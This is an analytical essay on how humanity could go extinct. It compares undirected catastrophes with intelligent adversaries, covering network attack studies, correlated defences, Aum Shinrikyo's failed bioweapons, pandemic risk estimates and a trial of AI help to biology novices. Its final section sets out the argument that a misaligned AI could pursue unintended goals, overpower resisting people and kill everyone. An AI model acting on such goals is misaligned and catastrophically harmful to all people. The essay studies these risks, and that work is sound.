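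Small groups can also lose skills they already have. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez says that some Polynesian islanders forgot how to build boats and that at least one group of Tasmanians forgot how to make fire, though historians dispute the Tasmanian story. When few people learn a craft, the next generation may have nobody as good as the best of the last one.

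Survivors might also fight. Rodriguez argues that people would stop once there was enough food for those who were left. Commenters answered that people also fight out of revenge or fear, and that an economy based on scavenging would reward armed gangs instead of farmers. Both seem likely in some places. But fighting could cause extinction only if it happened on both of New Zealand's main islands, in Tasmania, in Chile and everywhere else that people had survived.

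### What past crashes show

The Black Death killed about half of Europe's people. The survivors had more land each, and the poorest could demand higher wages because labour was scarce. Hiroshima lost at least a quarter of its people and about 90 percent of its buildings, but Wiblin and Harris say some trains were running again on the second day.

The main weakness of these examples is that help or trade could come from outside. Volunteers from nearby cities brought equipment to Hiroshima, but no such cities would exist after a worldwide collapse. The epidemics that colonists carried to the Americas are a closer comparison in the share of people killed, but the climate there hadn't changed. The evidence is weakest for the most important case, because no society has lost 99.99 percent of its people and also had its harvests fail.

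### Stuck, or struck again

Survivors could last for centuries without rebuilding an advanced civilisation. A permanent collapse would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction, because people can live as farmers or hunter-gatherers indefinitely. But a later disaster could kill them all before they recover.

The population could recover quickly. At 2.2 percent a year, the fastest growth the world has seen, it would multiply by ten in about a century, so 800,000 people could become 8 billion in a little over 400 years. That rate is optimistic, because the world's population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year for most of the history of farming. Technology might take longer to recover. Dartnell warns that a few hundred people would probably be too few to keep farming going, and might fall back into hunting and gathering, which is hard to escape. The Romans left concrete structures standing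 all over Europe, but by Rodriguez's account nobody made proper use of the material again until about 1800.

Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take 2,000 years at most, while Hanson allowed up to 20,000 for a group of 100. If r is the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes, the chance of dying out during a recovery that takes t years is

1 − e^(−rt).

With Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction is at most 0.2 percent over 2,000 years and 2 percent over 20,000. With their most cautious limit, 1 in 14,000 a year, it could be as high as 13 percent over 2,000 years and 76 percent over 20,000. Recovery time therefore matters a great deal if the natural risk is near the cautious limit.

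People could add to that risk. Weapons would outlast the governments that controlled them, and a society that recovered might fight another nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession could cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two airliners collided on a runway. An attack on another airport had diverted planes there, leaving it so crowded that aircraft had to taxi along the runway.

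### Disasters that would reach everyone

A few undirected events could still kill everyone. Strange matter, vacuum decay or a planet-wide burst of gamma rays would leave nowhere safe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give another example, a deadly toxin spread through the entire atmosphere.

An asteroid would have to be very large to kill everyone. The Chicxulub asteroid killed almost every land animal heavier than about 25 kg, which suggests that a species of our size would be vulnerable, but those animals had no stored food, boats or fires. A much larger impact could have similar effects everywhere, and Rodriguez accepts that this would kill everyone.

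Mirror bacteria are the most worrying biological possibility, if they could spread as widely as some biologists fear. An ordinary epidemic spreads through infected people or animals, so an isolated island can escape it. Bacteria that lived in soil and seawater could reach the island without visitors, and if they also killed crops, the people there couldn't simply wait in a shelter.

Dispersal would also fail against something that lowered fertility everywhere. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would fall to about 1,000 in 23 generations, or roughly 600 years. No refuge would help if the cause were in the air or water, although people would have a long time to find a remedy.

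### How likely is a global catastrophe to kill everyone?

In the formula p = c × g × e, e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. For an undirected event, e depends most on how many people survive the first few years.

Grilo combined Rodriguez's judgements with public forecasts of how many people various catastrophes might kill. His figures imply that e is about 2.6 percent for a nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which seems too high even on his own assumptions. He gives an average extinction risk of 55 percent for catastrophes that kill more than 95 percent of people and damage both infrastructure and climate, but joining the points he lists with straight lines gives an average of about 14 percent. Correcting this and his related averages lowers e to about 1 percent. The result still depends on guesses, including his assumption that a death toll of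 99.9 percent is as likely as one of 96 percent.

For most undirected catastrophes, 1 percent is probably too high. A pandemic, a long blackout or a large eruption would be very unlikely to leave fewer than a million survivors, and Rodriguez's estimates are alarming only below that number. There is no record to check this against. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that extinction would take something that has either been very improbable in the past or never happened.

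A single average for e also hides how much of the risk comes from rare catastrophes. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 undirected global catastrophes each have a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that the remaining one is certain to. The average for e is then about 0.2 percent, and half of it comes from that one catastrophe.

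## How does an intelligent adversary change the odds?

An intelligent adversary can make a long and unlikely chain of events much more likely, because it can choose each move based on what has already gone wrong. But unlike an accident, this route to extinction requires an adversary that exists and wants extinction to happen.

### Few steps or many tries

When nobody is steering a chain of events, every extra step lowers the chance that it reaches the end. If the chain has k independent steps and each has a chance p of happening, then

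P(whole chain) = p^k.

The basic case for worrying about simple triggers is that one unlikely step can be more likely than several likelier steps all happening. A disaster that needs six steps, each with a 1 in 3 chance, has a 1 in 729 chance of happening. A disaster that needs only one step, with a 1 in 100 chance, is about seven times as likely.

If someone can keep trying the six-step route, the chance of eventual success grows with each try, as the chance of a mistaken missile launch grows over the years. Eight independent tries make the route more likely to succeed than the single step, and 500 give it about a 50 percent chance, since 1 − (728/729)^500 is about 0.5.

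Accidents can get repeated chances too. A six-step accident that gets one chance a year also has about a 50 percent chance of happening within 500 years. The adversary's advantage is that it can keep its progress and learn between tries. If it had to start again after every failure, it would need to attempt about 1,092 steps, on average, to get six successes in a row, compared with 18 if it could repeat only the step that failed. If learning doubled its chance of success at each step, the whole route would be 64 times as likely to work.

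| How the adversary tries the six-step route | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Once, with a 1 in 3 chance at each step | 1 in 729 |
| 500 independent tries | About 1 in 2 |
| Once, with a 2 in 3 chance at each step | 1 in 11 |
| Unlimited tries, but each failure has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in permanent capture | 1 in 74 |

The last row shows how much the argument depends on failure going unpunished. If each try succeeds with chance s, and each failure ends the campaign with chance k, the chance of ever succeeding is

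s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × k).

The tries may not be independent either. If a plan has a 1 in 729 chance because it relies on an idea that is probably wrong, repeating it 500 times won't help. Defenders also learn from failed attempts, so later tries may be harder than the first.

### Random failure and targeted attack

Suppose a system has 1,000 parts and stops working if it loses one vital part. A fault in a random part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the vital one, and 500 different parts would have to fail to raise the chance to 50 percent. An attacker who knows which part is vital needs to hit only that one. Without that knowledge, the attacker's odds are no better than those of a random fault, so the attacker's whole advantage comes from knowing which part is vital.

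Backups help much more against accidents than against an informed attacker. Suppose a system of 1,000 nodes has two vital ones and needs only one of them to keep working. An attacker who knows which nodes are vital can disable the system with two strikes, but two random faults have only a 1 in 499,500 chance of hitting both. If the system had only one vital node, two random faults would have a 1 in 500 chance of hitting it, so the backup makes this accident about 1,000 times less likely.

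In the preprint of *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) tested larger networks in which many nodes matter to different degrees. They built two models, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the "exponential" model, links join random pairs of nodes, so most nodes have about the same number of links. In the "scale-free" model, new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, so a few hubs end up with far more than the rest.

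The team then removed nodes at random to imitate failures, and in order from most links to fewest to imitate an attack. They measured the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes, and the size of the largest group of nodes that remained connected.

In the scale-free model, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random did not lengthen the average path, because most of those nodes had few links, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. In the exponential model, random and targeted removal had nearly the same effect, because no nodes had far more links than the rest.

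They repeated the test on a map of the Internet and a sample of the web. This table gives the share of nodes they had to remove before each network broke into small pieces.

| Network | Nodes | Random removal | Most-linked nodes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential model | 10,000 | About 28% | About 28% |
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | Shrank slowly, with no sharp break | About 18% |
| Internet map | 6,209 | Held together at high rates | About 3% |
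| Web sample | 325,729 | Held together at high rates | 6.7% |

Even on the Internet map, 3 percent is nearly 190 nodes, so the attacker would have to hit far more than one weak point.

Engineers soon questioned whether these results apply to real infrastructure. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) pointed out that knowing how many links each node has doesn't tell you where the hubs are. It compared small networks that had the same number of links per node but were laid out differently. When the hubs were in the middle, removing them crippled the network. In a layout based on a real American academic network, the hubs were at the edge, and losing one cut off only the local users who connected through it. That layout could also carry more than 100 times as much traffic, so engineers have a strong reason to prefer it. The criticism doesn't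 directly refute the result of Albert and colleagues, because it concerns physical routers, while their map showed links between whole networks.

Doyle and colleagues thought the Internet's real weakness was that its parts can do harm while still running, as when attackers spread viruses through it or flood it with traffic. Simulating an attack by removing nodes from a map of the Internet doesn't capture this kind of harm.

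Power grids need to be tested separately from other networks, because electricity doesn't simply take the shortest path. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated blackouts in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test system in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* Losing 10 random nodes caused an average blackout of 20 percent, and losing the 10 that carried the most power caused one of 72 percent. Losing the 10 that carried the least caused one of only 5 percent, so a badly informed attacker could do less damage than an accident that hit nodes at random.

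Hines and colleagues also found that maps of connections poorly predicted the size of any particular blackout. *Context-Independent Centrality Measures Underestimate the Vulnerability of Power Grids* (2013) argues that such maps can make a grid look safer than it is. In *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási had acknowledged that robustness almost always depends partly on how a system behaves over time, a factor they left out.

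*A Network-of-Networks Model for Electrical Infrastructure Networks* (2015) reports that all the grid studies it reviewed agree on the difference between random and targeted damage. For networks in general, there may be no simple rule. *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes one study in which denser food webs coped better with losing species, and another in which denser networks of species that help each other coped worse. None of this research measures how many people would die, so it is weaker evidence that an adversary could cause extinction than that an adversary could cause a catastrophe more easily than an accident could.

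### Defences that fail together

Suppose three defences each stop 90 percent of accidents. If they fail independently, only 1 accident in 1,000 gets past all three.

Three defences that each stop 90 percent of adversaries when tested alone could still let through 1 in 10 when combined. This would happen if one adversary in ten were skilled enough to beat all three and the other nine couldn't beat any. The second and third defences would then add nothing, because any adversary that beat the first would also beat them.

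Most real cases would fall in between. If an adversary that has beaten one defence has an even chance of beating each of the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40.

An adversary's planning can push the result further towards 1 in 10. An accident happens regardless of the state of the defences, but an adversary that knows about all three can wait until it has a way past every one. It can also look for something the defences all depend on, such as a power supply or the same few officials.

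Accidents also sometimes defeat several defences at once. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and the tsunami flooded its backup generators. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against storing the plan for a power cut on computers, which is a smaller version of the same mistake. Engineers can look for such shared weaknesses and fix them, but an adversary can search for the ones they missed.

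Extra defences still help against an adversary. It must learn about and prepare for each one, and that preparation gives other people more chances to notice.

### When the attacker reacts

To assess the risk of a reactor accident, engineers multiply the probabilities of the separate things that would have to go wrong. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security took a similar approach to terrorism, using the formula

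risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × harm done.

Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the probability of an attack can't be treated as fixed, because attackers can change their plans. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to the risk estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by how likely they are. If the attackers learn of the ranking and avoid the top two because they expect strong defences there, the ranking becomes wrong. If they choose the top one instead, the ranking becomes right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate because they would have followed that too.

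If security varies from day to day, an attacker who waits for a weak moment will succeed more often than one who doesn't.

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can choose between plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of working, and plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked and nobody had prepared. The defender has the resources for either strong protection against one plan, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or weaker protection against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000.

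Plan B looks better for the attacker, so a defender who treats the probabilities as fixed would have reason to protect only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40 percent chance that they will learn it wouldn't and switch to A.

| Protection | Average deaths if the attacker can't check plan B | Average deaths if the attacker can check plan B |
|---|---|---|
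| Strong, against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Weaker, against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox therefore recommend choosing the defence whose worst outcome is least bad. In this example, that is the weaker protection against both plans.

They also claim that the defender is safest if the attacker can check both plans, because the attacker will sometimes give up. Their numbers don't support this. With no protection in place, such an attacker would strike 72 percent of the time and succeed every time it struck, while one who couldn't check either plan would succeed only 60 percent of the time.

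Past attacks can mislead as well. In another of their invented examples, the defender knows only the bottom row of this table.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both elite and non-elite attackers would do better with attack B than with attack A. Attack A seems about four times as likely to succeed when the two groups are combined, but only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender blocks A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

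Intelligence analysts could allow for what terrorists know when estimating the odds. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox argued that this could be "worse than useless" if the attacker knows things the analysts don't. That is a strong objection to relying on one number, but analysts can also assign probabilities to the different things an attacker might know.

In adversarial risk analysis, which Insua and colleagues proposed in 2009, the defender lists possible versions of the attacker's goals and beliefs, estimates how likely each is, and works out what an attacker of each kind would do in response to each defence. This gives a separate set of attack probabilities for every defence. Unlike most game theory, according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), the method solves the problem for only one side, usually the defender, and uses only what that side knows.

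Suppose the defender expects an 80 percent chance of an attack on one city and a 20 percent chance of an attack on another. Guarding the first city reduces its chance to 10 percent. If the second city's chance stayed at 20 percent, the total chance of an attack would fall from 100 to 30 percent. But if many attackers switched to the second city, raising its chance to 60 percent, the total would fall only to 70 percent.

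The reference list of *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) includes applications of the method to counterterrorism, Somali piracy and cybersecurity. The calculations can grow exponentially, according to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), because defenders have to model the attacker's decisions as well as their own. For extinction, the lack of evidence is probably a bigger problem, because analysts can study hundreds of pirate attacks but have almost no record of people seriously trying to kill everyone.

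The same problem affects the formula p = c × g × e. Storing more food lowers e for an asteroid without making an impact more likely. But if a defence halves one factor for one method of attack, an adversary may switch to another method, so the total risk could fall by much less than half.

### Looking for survivors

Most undirected disasters eventually weaken, as when soot falls out of the air or an epidemic runs out of people to infect. But with an agency risk, the adversary can keep looking for survivors.

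Suppose n groups of people survive, and each year an adversary has a chance h of finding and destroying any particular group. If the searches are independent, the chance that it has destroyed every group after t years is

(1 − (1 − h)^t)^n.

Scattering can delay the survivors' extinction by decades, but it doesn't protect them indefinitely. If the adversary has a 10 percent chance of finding each of 800 groups in a given year, it has only a 1.6 percent chance of destroying them all within 50 years but a 98 percent chance within a century.

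If the adversary has a 1 percent chance of finding a single well-hidden group each year, that group has a 37 percent chance of lasting the century. A few good hiding places may therefore protect humanity better than hundreds of ordinary ones.

These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out much of what would happen. Groups could move, split up, warn each other or fight back. The adversary would also have to keep operating and stay motivated for a century, perhaps in a ruined world.

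An adversary could also prepare for the ways people plan to survive. A shelter with a well-known location protects people from a dust cloud as well as a secret one does, but an adversary would know where to look for it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest preparing responses that would still work after infrastructure and social order had broken down.

They also point out that an agent trying to reach everyone might not want to kill them. For instance, a government could try to give every person on Earth a medical treatment without knowing it was fatal.

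### What an adversary needs first

These advantages matter only if an adversary exists, wants an outcome that requires everyone's death, has the means to cause it, stays undetected for long enough, and goes ahead despite any attempt to deter it. Each condition is another step, so the argument about counting steps applies to adversaries too.

If each of the five conditions had an even chance of being true, all five would hold 1 time in 32. With a 1 in 5 chance each, all five would hold 1 time in 3,125, well below the simple trigger's 1 in 100 chance, even before counting any difficulty in carrying out the plan. These figures are too low because the conditions aren't independent. A very capable agent would probably also be better at hiding and harder to deter. Nobody knows how much this raises the true chance. A human group would probably find it hardest to get the means, while it is uncertain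 whether a misaligned AI of this kind will ever exist.

People can also threaten an adversary, bargain with it, or convince it that its plan would fail, none of which is possible with an accident. Brown and Cox note that deterrence is important in security but plays no part in assessing the safety of engineered systems. Threats may not work on someone who is willing to die, but even that person may not attempt a plan that looks hopeless.

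An accident can happen without anyone intending harm, and some of the means already exist, such as the nuclear missiles on alert today. In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip set off a false alarm that led American bomber crews to start their engines. Deterrence can't prevent a chip from failing, and police can't uncover the failure in advance because nobody plotted it.

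## Could a small group of people deliberately cause extinction?

No known group has both wanted to kill everyone and had the means to do it. Governments have had the most dangerous weapons, but they want their own people to survive. The few people who seem to have wanted everyone dead have been badly equipped.

### Who would want everyone dead?

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies in detail but had paid little attention to the people who might use them. A weapon can't destroy the world until somebody uses it, by mistake or on purpose. Torres imagined two worlds. In one, the inhabitants are peaceful and compassionate but have many technologies that could wipe them out. In the other, they love war but have only one such technology. The warlike world is much more likely to destroy itself, but someone who counted only the technologies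 would conclude that the peaceful one was more dangerous.

Torres then asks who would press a button that kills everyone. That person would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die. Torres lists five types of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe, but only some of them would want extinction.

| Type of agent | Example | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with a grudge | The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 | To kill as many people at their school as they could |
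| Radical environmentalists | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel in 2010 | An end to human births |
| Apocalyptic religious groups | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | A war to end the world, which its own members would survive |
| Rogue states | North Korea | Power, and their own survival |
| Superintelligent AI | None so far | Unknown |

The evidence for the individuals is thin. Torres argues that the Columbine attackers would probably have pressed the button, but this is a guess. By Torres's own account, they wanted to take revenge on bullies and show others who was boss, and the second aim requires those others to be alive. Torres accepts that such cases may seem too anecdotal to be useful, but replies that if one person could destroy the world, the rare exceptions are the people to study.

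Some environmentalists have come closer to openly calling for human extinction. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) quotes the Gaia Liberation Front, which argued that only human extinction could save the planet. It also mentions R.I.S.E., a group that hoped to protect nature by killing most, but not all, of humanity. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial society and regarded any deaths as a side effect.

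Some religious groups have tried to bring about the end of the world, and others have killed themselves, as 39 members of Heaven's Gate did in 1997. Torres knew of no notable group that had set out to do both.

States and political terrorists need survivors to achieve their goals. North Korea's government wants to keep its power and al-Qaeda wanted to change how people live, so neither would gain anything from human extinction. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they expect to survive. Torres (2016) points out in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* that many more people might therefore want a global catastrophe than want extinction. States could still cause extinction by mistake, for instance by using so many nuclear weapons that the effects on the climate killed everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any government had tried to build a biological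 weapon capable of causing extinction, but they warn that a government might want one as a deterrent.

Being willing to die also makes it harder to cause extinction, because people who die in their own attack can't look for survivors. They would need a weapon that reached everyone without their help, which is why researchers worry most about engineered diseases. AI is the only agent on Torres's list that could kill every human and keep operating afterwards.

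### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known private biological weapons programme. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) give the best account of it in *Aum Shinrikyo*. They interviewed former leaders of the cult, including some on death row, whom nobody seems to have questioned in detail about the programme before. Bleek summarises their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and says he worked on the early stages of the study.

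The cult began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse. Later he taught that it was inevitable and only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 election, when the cult spent millions of dollars on its candidates and won hardly any votes.

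By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. It owned businesses and required members to sign over their property, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Aum had collected more than $1 billion in assets.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that Aum wanted biological weapons to cause extinction. Other evidence suggests that Aum was willing to kill almost everyone but intended some people to survive. Asahara promised that his followers would survive, and Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who studied the cult, told Tricycle that it wanted to destroy a defiled world so that a pure new people could replace it.

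In 1990 and 1993, members of Aum Shinrikyo released what they hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, they harmed nobody. One member fell into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly poison and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of illness. Aum's chemical weapons were more effective. Its nerve gas attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

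The cult had enough money, but the man in charge of its biological work had trained in virology, and the project depended on bacteria, which take practical experience to grow. About a dozen leaders carried out the attacks themselves and even drove the trucks. This kept the plans secret, but the leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara and were easily distracted, spending time on plans for earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. The police were slow to investigate, yet the cult was so afraid of raids that it shelved its weapons programmes several times.

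*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) suggests that cults may be the organisations least suited to this work, because an atmosphere of paranoia and fantasy impairs scientific judgement. Asahara instead concluded that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved the problem that stopped it, several others would probably have stopped it later. This is good evidence that money, determination and some scientific training aren't enough.

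The Aum case is much weaker evidence about what another group could do. Under the 1 ÷ (n + 2) rule, which Barrett and colleagues applied to false alarms, the next serious attempt after one failure has a 1 in 3 chance of success. The figure is that high mainly because one case can establish so little. Aum also kept trying after repeated failures and eventually killed people with a different weapon. A calmer group with the right specialists might avoid many of Aum's mistakes.

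The Aum case is also weak evidence about extinction. Neither of the biological weapons Aum seriously pursued spreads from person to person, so even complete success would have left most of the world unharmed.

### Guessing the odds of a deliberate pandemic

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the chance that biological weapons or engineered diseases would cause extinction. No such event is on record, so they used three methods and described the results as rough guesses.

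The first figure comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.05 percent for a natural one. The question was exactly the right one, but the answers were opinions, and people who attend such a conference may worry more than most.

For another estimate, they began with a report that put the chance of an American laboratory accident starting a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent a year. They doubled this because the report judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, and multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research happens in the United States. Finally, they guessed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe:

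yearly risk = accident risk × 2 × 4 ÷ 10,000.

The result is between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year. Only half of that comes from deliberate misuse.

Their remaining method uses the sizes of past attacks and wars. Small attacks are common and large ones are rare, and the numbers roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack less likely by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism that factor is about three, so

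P(an attack kills more than x people) = x^(−0.5).

For 5 billion people, this is about 1 in 71,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and guessed that a tenth of the attacks that killed 5 billion people would lead to extinction. They made a similar calculation for wars, guessing that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the very worst ones.

| Method | What it covers | Chance of extinction per century |
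|---|---|---|
| Survey | Engineered pandemics (by 2100) | 1 in 50 |
| Laboratory research | Accidents and misuse, half each | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Past terrorism | Deliberate attacks | 1 in 7,100 |
| Past wars | Biological warfare | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, and most of that gap comes from guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary", and if it were 1 in 100, the laboratory estimate would be a hundred times higher. In the terrorism estimate, changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 makes an attack that kills 5 billion people about nine times less likely.

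That estimate also extrapolates from attacks with a few thousand casualties to one about a million times larger. The extrapolation is about deaths, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties, Aum's, reaches that number only if the injured are counted. On the other hand, a contagious disease could spread from person to person, unlike a bomb or a gas, so past attacks may understate the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider their calculated figures conservative because the figures leave out the possibility that new technology will make such weapons much easier to build.

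### Thorstad's objection

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. That is more than 200 times the highest estimate Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated, but close to the survey figure.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises such figures in a series of essays, *Exaggerating the risks*. He gives a dozen reasons to doubt that the risk is high, then examines the arguments for a high risk and concludes that they are too weak to overcome those reasons. He points out that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good), and argues that even these lower estimates have little credible support.

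One reader replied that Thorstad was overconfident too. Thorstad had written that most experts doubted the high estimates, but the reader found that one of his essays cited only three sources for this, two of which involved the same researcher. Other people who work on these risks say they can't publish their best arguments, because a detailed account of how a disease could kill everyone might help someone create such a disease. That is a sensible reason not to publish, but it means outsiders can't check the claim. Some of the disagreement may also be about definitions, since Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe and not only extinction.

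Thorstad is right that nobody has published good evidence for a figure as high as 1 in 30. But weak arguments for a high risk don't show that the risk is low, and a guess of 1 in 10,000 is no better supported than a guess of 1 in 100. The strongest evidence on his side is that there were survivors even in the worst epidemic losses Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, 98 percent of the Western Abenaki of North America.

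### Does AI give more people the skills?

Aum lacked practical skill more than money, so a tool that could supply that skill would matter a great deal. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do better than experts on some written tests of biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from late 2024, found that studies of AI's biological risks were few and often speculative, and that the models of the time didn't seem to pose an immediate risk.

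In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

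| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of those tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So AI may have made the novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. The AI group got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this didn't help more of them finish.

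The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect at these completion rates. Experts had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to succeed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

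The tasks were also easier than a real project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to join the steps together. But the novices had only four hours a day, whereas a determined group could take years and hire specialists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Developers were already more cautious than this result would suggest. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies said they were acting without proof that the models had this ability. The trial ran the models without safety filters, so refusals don't explain the weak results. However, those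 models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

### When motive meets skill

Suppose that 1 person in 10 million would kill everyone if they could. There would be about 830 such people in the world, but only those with the necessary skill would be dangerous. If skill and motive are unrelated, the chance that at least one skilled person has the motive is

1 − (1 − m)^N,

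where m is the share of people with the motive and N is the number with the skill.

| People with the skill | Chance that at least one has the motive |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 10 |
| 10 million | 63% |

The figure for motive is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. As long as few people have the skill to cause extinction, the danger grows almost in proportion to their number. A technology that gave a thousand times as many people that skill would therefore make the danger nearly a thousand times greater, even if no one became more hateful.

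Having the skill probably makes a person less likely to have the motive, because people who spend years training usually acquire careers, families and colleagues who might notice something wrong. But some people have both. In 2001, somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians and killed five people. The US Department of Justice concluded that the sender was an Army scientist who worked on anthrax, though he died before he could stand trial. If that conclusion is right, one trained insider killed people with anthrax after a cult with thousands of members had tried and failed.

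A leader can also use other people's skills without telling them the plan. Many of the ordinary members who worked in Aum's weapons facilities seem not to have known what they were making. An omnicidal leader would therefore need specialists who follow orders more than specialists who want extinction, although each additional person increases the risk of a leak.

Even someone with the motive and skill would find it very hard to cause extinction, because their disease would have to reach and kill almost everyone. If there were a 1 in 10 chance of such an attempt this century, and 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 100,000. A disease designed to kill everyone might have a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, but nobody knows how much better.

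## Could a misaligned AI become such an adversary?

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, could in principle become an adversary that kills everyone. No AI system today seems able to do this. Researchers disagree about whether a future one could, and whether it would have any reason to.

The argument that it could happen has five premises:

1. People build AI agents that are better than humans at planning, science and persuasion.
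2. At least one of these agents pursues goals that its makers didn't intend.
3. People are an obstacle to those goals, or are using something the agent needs.
4. The agent can win if people resist.
5. It then kills everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect of changing the environment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, defend a strong version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly be misaligned and cause human extinction. They don't think it is inevitable that someone will build one, and they want governments to ban it.

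The chances of these premises multiply. Suppose someone has built such an agent, and a reader gives each of the four remaining premises a 95 percent chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that everyone dies is then 81 percent. If an objection cuts one premise to 10 percent, the total falls to 9 percent. Cutting all four to 50 percent gives 6 percent, so one strong objection lowers the total almost as much as moderate doubts about every premise.

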